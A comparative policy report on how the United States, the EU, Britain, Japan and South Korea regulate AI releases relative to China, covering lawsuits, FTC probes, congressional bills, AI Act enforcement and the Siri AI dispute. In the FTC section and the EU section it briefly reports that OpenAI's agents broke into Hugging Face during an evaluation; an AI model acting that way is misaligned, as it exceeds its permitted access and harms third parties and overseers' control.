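Lawsuits can change an AI product in the United States even without an AI law. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the companion app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had talked to one of its characters for months, died by suicide. A federal judge let most of the case proceed in May 2025. That November, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats with its characters. The company was also under pressure from other families and regulators, so the lawsuit was probably only part of the reason. The result resembles China's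 2026 ban on virtual partners for minors, but it applied to one company and came after the harm.

State attorneys general can sue AI companies under ordinary consumer-protection law, as Kentucky's did with Character.AI in January 2026. States also write their own AI laws, such as California's SB 53, which took effect the same month. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same compute threshold as in China's draft export controls. Large developers must publish their safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million. SB 53 doesn't require the state to approve a model, so a developer can launch as soon as its paperwork is ready.

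At the federal level, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic became public on 30 September, a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). By mid-October, the FTC had subpoenaed both companies over safety incidents (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). AI companies had disclosed several such incidents over the summer. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation that involved an unreleased model, so a check only at launch would have come too late to prevent it.

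The FTC had announced no penalty against either company by early December, and an investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law. These controls could still delay a launch if a company's lawyers expect the product to bring lawsuits. Such delays are as hard to count as the products that Chinese companies never submit for filing.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a ban or a licensing system for frontier AI. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the strictest prominent proposal, a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI and could change the definition of "advanced". *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission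 to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. The bill would go well beyond China's filing system, which does not restrict training.

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier models under a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argues that a civilian agency would be more transparent and easier to question than the national security agencies.

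Democrats won control of Congress in November, but the new members take their seats only in January 2027. Any bill not passed by then lapses and has to be reintroduced. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that new laws would also have to survive a veto by President Trump, who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a licensing law would need many Republican votes or Trump's consent.

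Narrower rules have better prospects. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) quotes governance expert Nuala O'Connor, who sees support in both parties for safety requirements, possibly including independent tests and incident reports. It also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, although those who agree on this may disagree about almost any bill.

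### Four comparisons with China

China publishes more of its requirements beforehand, including the pass marks in its national standard. The American benchmark is classified and the framework is unpublished. After a dispute, though, outsiders learn more in the United States. Anthropic published its objections on the day of the order, and Bloomberg published the government's letter four days later. No Chinese developer is known to have published anything similar about a failed filing.

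The United States has intervened in AI releases over cyber capability, while China intervenes mostly over content. Each government could therefore approve a model that the other would stop. China's security assessment would not have measured how well Fable finds software flaws, and CAISI would have had no reason to block a chatbot over its answers about Taiwan.

The American interventions of June and July did not cover political speech, whereas China's controls cover it from the training data to the filters. Under the First Amendment, a general requirement that models give approved political answers would be very hard to defend in court. The closest American equivalent is a July 2025 executive order against "woke AI", which sets conditions for models that federal agencies buy, so a company that doesn't want those contracts can ignore it.

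**Can a court review the decision?** American courts are more independent than China's, but they have less power over export controls than over most other agency decisions. The US Code exempts most export-control functions from the usual rules on public comment and judicial review. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Jeffrey Kessler, Commerce's export-control chief, told a House committee that the Anthropic order had no interagency review and required none (S&P Global, 2026).

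The courts have helped Anthropic more in a separate dispute. Earlier in 2026 the administration labelled the company a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record for those actions "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But the order came about six months after the designation, long after an 18-day suspension would have ended.

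In China, a company can in principle sue an agency over an administrative decision, but none is publicly known to have sued over a refused chatbot filing. Decisions in the security review of foreign investment, such as the one that stopped Meta from buying Manus, are final by law.

### Which system is harder to predict?

Critics of the American approach include people who usually oppose regulation. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, calls the Anthropic order a bad idea applied badly. R Street researcher Adam Thierer told Nolan that the secret framework amounts to "de facto licensing" and could be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's policy. Anthropic let the government test Fable for weeks before the launch and still lost the product three days after it. A Chinese developer whose chatbot has passed its filing has some protection against such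 a surprise, although regulators can still withdraw it.

Defenders of the American approach can reply that its discretionary restrictions affect far fewer products than China's rules do. The restrictions of June and July covered five models from two companies, while China had 2,200 filed services and registered products by the end of October. An American start-up that builds a tutor or a travel assistant needs no filing number or bank of test questions. This is a strong reply as far as most developers are concerned, but the number of products understates the effect on users. Anthropic says Fable alone was available to hundreds of millions of people.

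For a frontier developer, the American review could also take longer in total than the Chinese one. A Chinese company usually waits only once, for about two months in Beijing. An American company that submitted four major models in a year, each for the full 30 days, would spend 120 days in review. The delay would be shorter if the company continued other preparations during the reviews, and few companies will have four such models in a year.

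## How do the European Union, Britain, Japan and South Korea compare?

None of these four requires companies to get government approval before launching a general-purpose chatbot. The European Union comes closest to China in strictness. It requires developers of frontier models to assess the risk of large-scale harm, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine them or take a model off the market. But the AI products missing from Europe have mostly run into privacy or competition law, not the EU's AI Act. Rules in Britain, Japan and South Korea have had little visible effect on when products come out.

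### What the EU asks of a frontier model

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for the products that use them. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models put on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

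Under the EU's AI Act, developers of models that pose a "systemic risk", roughly the frontier models, have extra duties. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control and threats to fundamental rights.

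The EU's threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53 and in China's draft export controls. At about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, the 2.8-trillion-parameter model in the export-control example would exceed the EU's threshold. If its developer offered it in Europe, the developer would have to assess whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, which China's security assessment doesn't require.

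The EU's AI Act exempts providers of free, open-weight models from some documentation requirements, unless the model poses a systemic risk. Providers of the largest Chinese open models therefore face stricter safety duties in Europe than in China, at least on paper.

A voluntary code of practice describes how a developer can comply with the EU's AI Act. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and names Meta as the most prominent company that has not signed. The Commission has promised to trust signatories more and to send other companies more requests for information. At about the time a signatory launches a frontier model, it gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report on the model's risks.

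A company in Paris can send its report and release the model without waiting for a reply, while a company in Shanghai has to wait until the CAC lists its chatbot.

### What the Commission can do about a model

The AI Office gained its powers of enforcement on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It can take three increasingly severe steps:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. If these are not enough, or if its panel of independent experts warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself, with access through an API or to the source code.
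3. It can order the company to fix a problem or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can evaluate a model even before its release. The developer still does not need permission to launch it.

The size of the possible fine depends on the company's worldwide annual turnover:

maximum fine = the larger of 3% of turnover and €15 million

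The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined 15% of that. Christoph estimates that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could be fined more than €9 billion, which is thousands of times the top fine in China's Cybersecurity Law.

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. On 24 August it sent model providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. No fine or forced withdrawal of a model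 under these powers had become public by early December.

The AI Office may also be too small for its task. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained to journalists that the EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face (Yicai).

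Pour Demain and other groups also object that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. China's filing system also relies on self-assessment, but the local CAC does some of its own testing before launch.

### The postponed rules for high-risk systems

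The Act comes closest to prior approval in its rules for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. The provider must show that such a system meets the requirements before selling it. Most providers may assess their own systems, but an outside body must assess some products.

These rules have not started yet. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards were not ready. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the EU published the final amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, on 24 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July. That was six days before the original deadline for many high-risk systems.

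| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems used on their own, for example in hiring, education or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on the market by 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
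| Ban on systems that generate sexual images without consent or child abuse material | – | 2 December 2026 |

The delay could lead companies to release some products earlier. The amendment keeps a grace period for systems already on the market when the rules start, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Most of those systems are exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly. A company with a nearly finished hiring tool therefore has a good reason to launch it in November 2027 rather than January 2028.

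Some of the EU AI Act already applies to ordinary chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, they have had to tell users that they are talking to a machine, and deepfakes must be labelled. China's labelling rules took effect 11 months earlier and give platforms and app stores more of the responsibility.

### Siri AI and the Digital Markets Act

The most prominent AI product missing from the EU is Siri AI. Apple introduced it on 8 June 2026 and announced the same day that iPhones and iPads in the EU would not get it. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) blames the Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest platforms give competitors access on equal terms. Apple says EU regulators would require it to give any company's assistant direct access to users' private data and control over other apps, without adequate protection.

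Apple had proposed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, through which competing assistants could safely use the same features. It wanted to launch Siri AI first and introduce the intermediary over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

The Commission describes the same talks differently. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called the decision "Apple's and Apple's only" and said that nothing in the law stops Apple from introducing new products, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). He said Apple asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other AI agent would have had an equal chance on the iPhone. Neowin's *EU Commission explains why Siri AI isn't launching in the EU* quotes the Commission as saying that Apple never developed a compliant proposal.

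Both accounts can be partly true. The law doesn't ban Siri AI, but it attaches a condition that Apple did not want to meet on launch day. Apple's security argument is reasonable, since an agent that can read messages and buy things is dangerous if hijacked. Apple also has an interest in keeping competitors' assistants at a disadvantage. Without the text of the proposals, outsiders can't judge whether the Trusted System Agent was a real solution or a way to gain 18 months.

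This is one of the few cases, though, where the effect of a single law, the Digital Markets Act, is fairly clear. Apple planned to offer Siri AI in the EU on Macs and Vision Pro headsets, which the AI Act and privacy law also cover. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) points out that the restriction affects the phone and tablet systems that the Digital Markets Act covers.

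Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, discussed the problem with the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026) reported no solution in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*. Chen (2026) noted in June, in *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*, that Chinese users are waiting too, but the dispute in Europe is about competitors' access to the phone.

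### Meta and European privacy law

Meta planned to launch its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe in summer 2024, and wanted to train its models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. The privacy group NOYB filed 11 complaints in several countries, and the Irish Data Protection Commission, Meta's main privacy regulator in the EU, asked Meta to hold off. *Meta ai assistant europe ireland privacy objections* quotes NOYB's founder, Max Schrems, who argued that Meta was claiming the right to use any data for any purpose as long as AI was involved.

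Meta AI arrived in Europe in March 2025, about nine months after that request, and Meta blamed the delay on Europe's "complex regulatory system". *Meta AI expands to Europe after regulatory delays* reports that Meta launched it in 41 European countries, but only as a text chatbot. 9to5Mac's *Meta AI chatbot rolling out to Europe after privacy delay* reports that the AI features of Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses were also missing. European privacy law therefore seems to have affected both the date and the form of the product.

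But Meta also had a choice. The regulator had objected to training on Europeans' posts, and Meta decided that an assistant without local data would be too poor to launch. The version it eventually released had not been trained on EU users' posts either, so Meta could perhaps have offered something similar in 2024.

Meta has also kept open-weight models out of the EU. In July 2024 it said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models there, which handle images as well as text, because European regulation was too unpredictable. It still planned to release text-only models there. Aussiedlerbote's *Meta Is Keeping Its Next Big AI Update Out of the EU* suggested that the AI Act probably worried Meta more than the Digital Markets Act did. Meta's complaint was too general to confirm this, and disputes over privacy were also under way. Meta wrote the exclusion into the licence, so a European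 company that obtained the weights would have had no right to use them.

Privacy regulators have also acted after launch. In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in the country for about four weeks. The order came before the EU adopted the AI Act.

American companies sometimes leave Europe out of a launch for reasons other than regulation. Meta launched its personal agent Muse in September 2026, at first only in the United States, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Nobody quoted in the article blames EU law. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, so Meta had reason to start with one country regardless of the rules elsewhere. Companies that want weaker rules also benefit from blaming regulation for a delay, so their statements are weaker evidence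 than a case like Siri AI on the Mac.

The AI Act itself may soon change more products. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, after X's chatbot Grok produced sexually explicit images of real people. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes the case and the ban that followed in the Omnibus. Since 2 December, the AI Act has prohibited systems that generate such images.

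### Britain

Britain has no general AI law and relies on each sector's regulators, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models with the developers' agreement. The institute and its American counterpart tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. The British institute can report problems and advise against a launch, but it cannot stop one.

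The institute has affected the form of products more than their release dates. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses during work on the safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Some of them led to fixes. No delay from this testing is publicly known, but a company that quietly fixed a serious flaw before launch would have no reason to announce a delay.

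Britain's privacy law is largely a copy of the EU's, and Meta paused its plans to train on users' posts in both places in June 2024. It resumed them in Britain that September, after talks with the British regulator, and launched its Meta AI assistant there in October, five months before its EU launch. The regulators' handling of the case may have mattered more than the wording of the law.

### Japan

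Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is mainly meant to develop the industry. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, it relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, and has no penalties for private companies. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and publish its findings, which might worry a company with a reputation to protect. Ordinary laws still apply, but Japanese copyright law lets developers train on protected works in most cases.

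Japan's government has tried to influence at least one product. In October 2025 it asked OpenAI to keep its video generator, Sora 2, from copying Japanese anime characters. OpenAI had promised copyright owners more control a few days earlier, so the request probably reinforced a change that was coming anyway. There is no good evidence that the AI Promotion Act has delayed a release.

### South Korea

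South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, both supports the industry and imposes duties on companies. Providers must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and label its output. They must also manage the risks of "high-impact" systems, such as those for healthcare or loans. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, a threshold few models reach, must assess and reduce safety risks. The highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

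South Korea's AI Basic Act requires no approval before launch and has had no visible effect on release dates so far. The country's privacy regulator has had a much clearer effect. In February 2025, before the act was in force, DeepSeek stopped new downloads of its app in South Korea after the regulator raised concerns about how the app handled personal data. Existing users could keep using the app, and it returned to the stores about ten weeks later.

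### Is China the most cautious of the six?

| | What triggers control | Approval before launch? | Main risks | Open weights covered? | Best-documented effect on a product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Offering an AI service to the mainland public | Yes | Political content; harm to users; loss of technology | Only once someone uses them in a public service; some releases need export registration | Apple Intelligence came about 20 months later than in the EU |
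| United States | Case-by-case concern about a frontier model | Not by law; voluntary federal review | Cyberattacks | Not by the federal review | Commerce restricted Claude Fable 5 for 18 days |
| European Union | Offering a model or system in the EU; extra duties above 10^25 operations | No for general-purpose models | Large-scale harm; fundamental rights; privacy; unfair competition | Yes, with fewer duties below the systemic-risk level | Siri AI is missing from iPhones and iPads |
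| Britain | A developer's agreement to testing; existing laws | No | Cyber and biological misuse; privacy | Only if the developer agrees to testing | OpenAI fixed weaknesses in its safeguards |
| Japan | A harmful use that the government decides to examine | No | Infringement of rights | No special rule | The government asked OpenAI to protect anime characters in Sora 2 |
| South Korea | Generative or high-impact AI; extra duties from 10^26 operations | No | Deception; harm in sensitive services; privacy | Apparently, with no general exemption | DeepSeek's app left the stores for about ten weeks |

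China is the most cautious of the six about releasing ordinary chatbots to the public and about what they say on politics, but not about every risk. Which of the six is most cautious depends on the product, as three imaginary examples show.

A chatbot that freely discussed the 1989 Tiananmen protests could not pass China's security assessment, but the other five would have no reason to stop it. A model that was exceptionally good at breaking into computer networks might pass the same assessment. The US government would be the most likely to hold it back, and the EU would require its developer to assess and reduce the danger. If a dominant phone maker built an assistant and shut out its competitors, the EU would be the first to object. In China, the rules did not make Tencent open WeChat to ByteDance's phone assistant.

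For severe risks such as biological weapons or loss of control, the EU has the strictest written rules. It requires frontier developers to assess these risks and can fine them if they don't, while China relies mostly on guidance. The United States has acted faster, as it did with Anthropic in June, whereas the European Commission has not yet publicly used its power to restrict a model.

The delays in the table are not enough to answer the question, because Apple's wait in China is weak evidence about domestic companies and Siri AI's absence in the EU is partly Apple's own decision. A small Chinese developer waits about two months in Beijing, while a small chatbot developer in Berlin, Tokyo or London normally doesn't have to wait.

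Enforcement could also change the ranking. The CAC already acts against thousands of AI products. Yicai reported that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the EU's 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be the single contact point for enforcing the AI Act. European companies that sell high-risk systems may face a strict rule in December 2027 that no regulator is ready to enforce.
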